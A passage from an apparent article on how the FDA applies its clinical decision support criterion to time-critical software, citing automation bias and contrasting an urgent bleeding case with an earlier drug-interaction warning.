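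The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, whatever explanation it gives, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which increases under time pressure. Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. At the town hall, the FDA said that software predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours fails the criterion because the decision is time-critical, but that not every warning about the next 24 hours does.

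A man with black stools and an INR of 7 may need treatment at once, so software that explains his bleeding could count as a device however good its explanation is. Six days earlier, when his doctor was about to prescribe the antibiotic, the same three triples could have appeared as an interaction warning. The FDA lists such warnings as an example of supporting a professional's decision. The doctor would have had time to look up the triples and choose another antibiotic.
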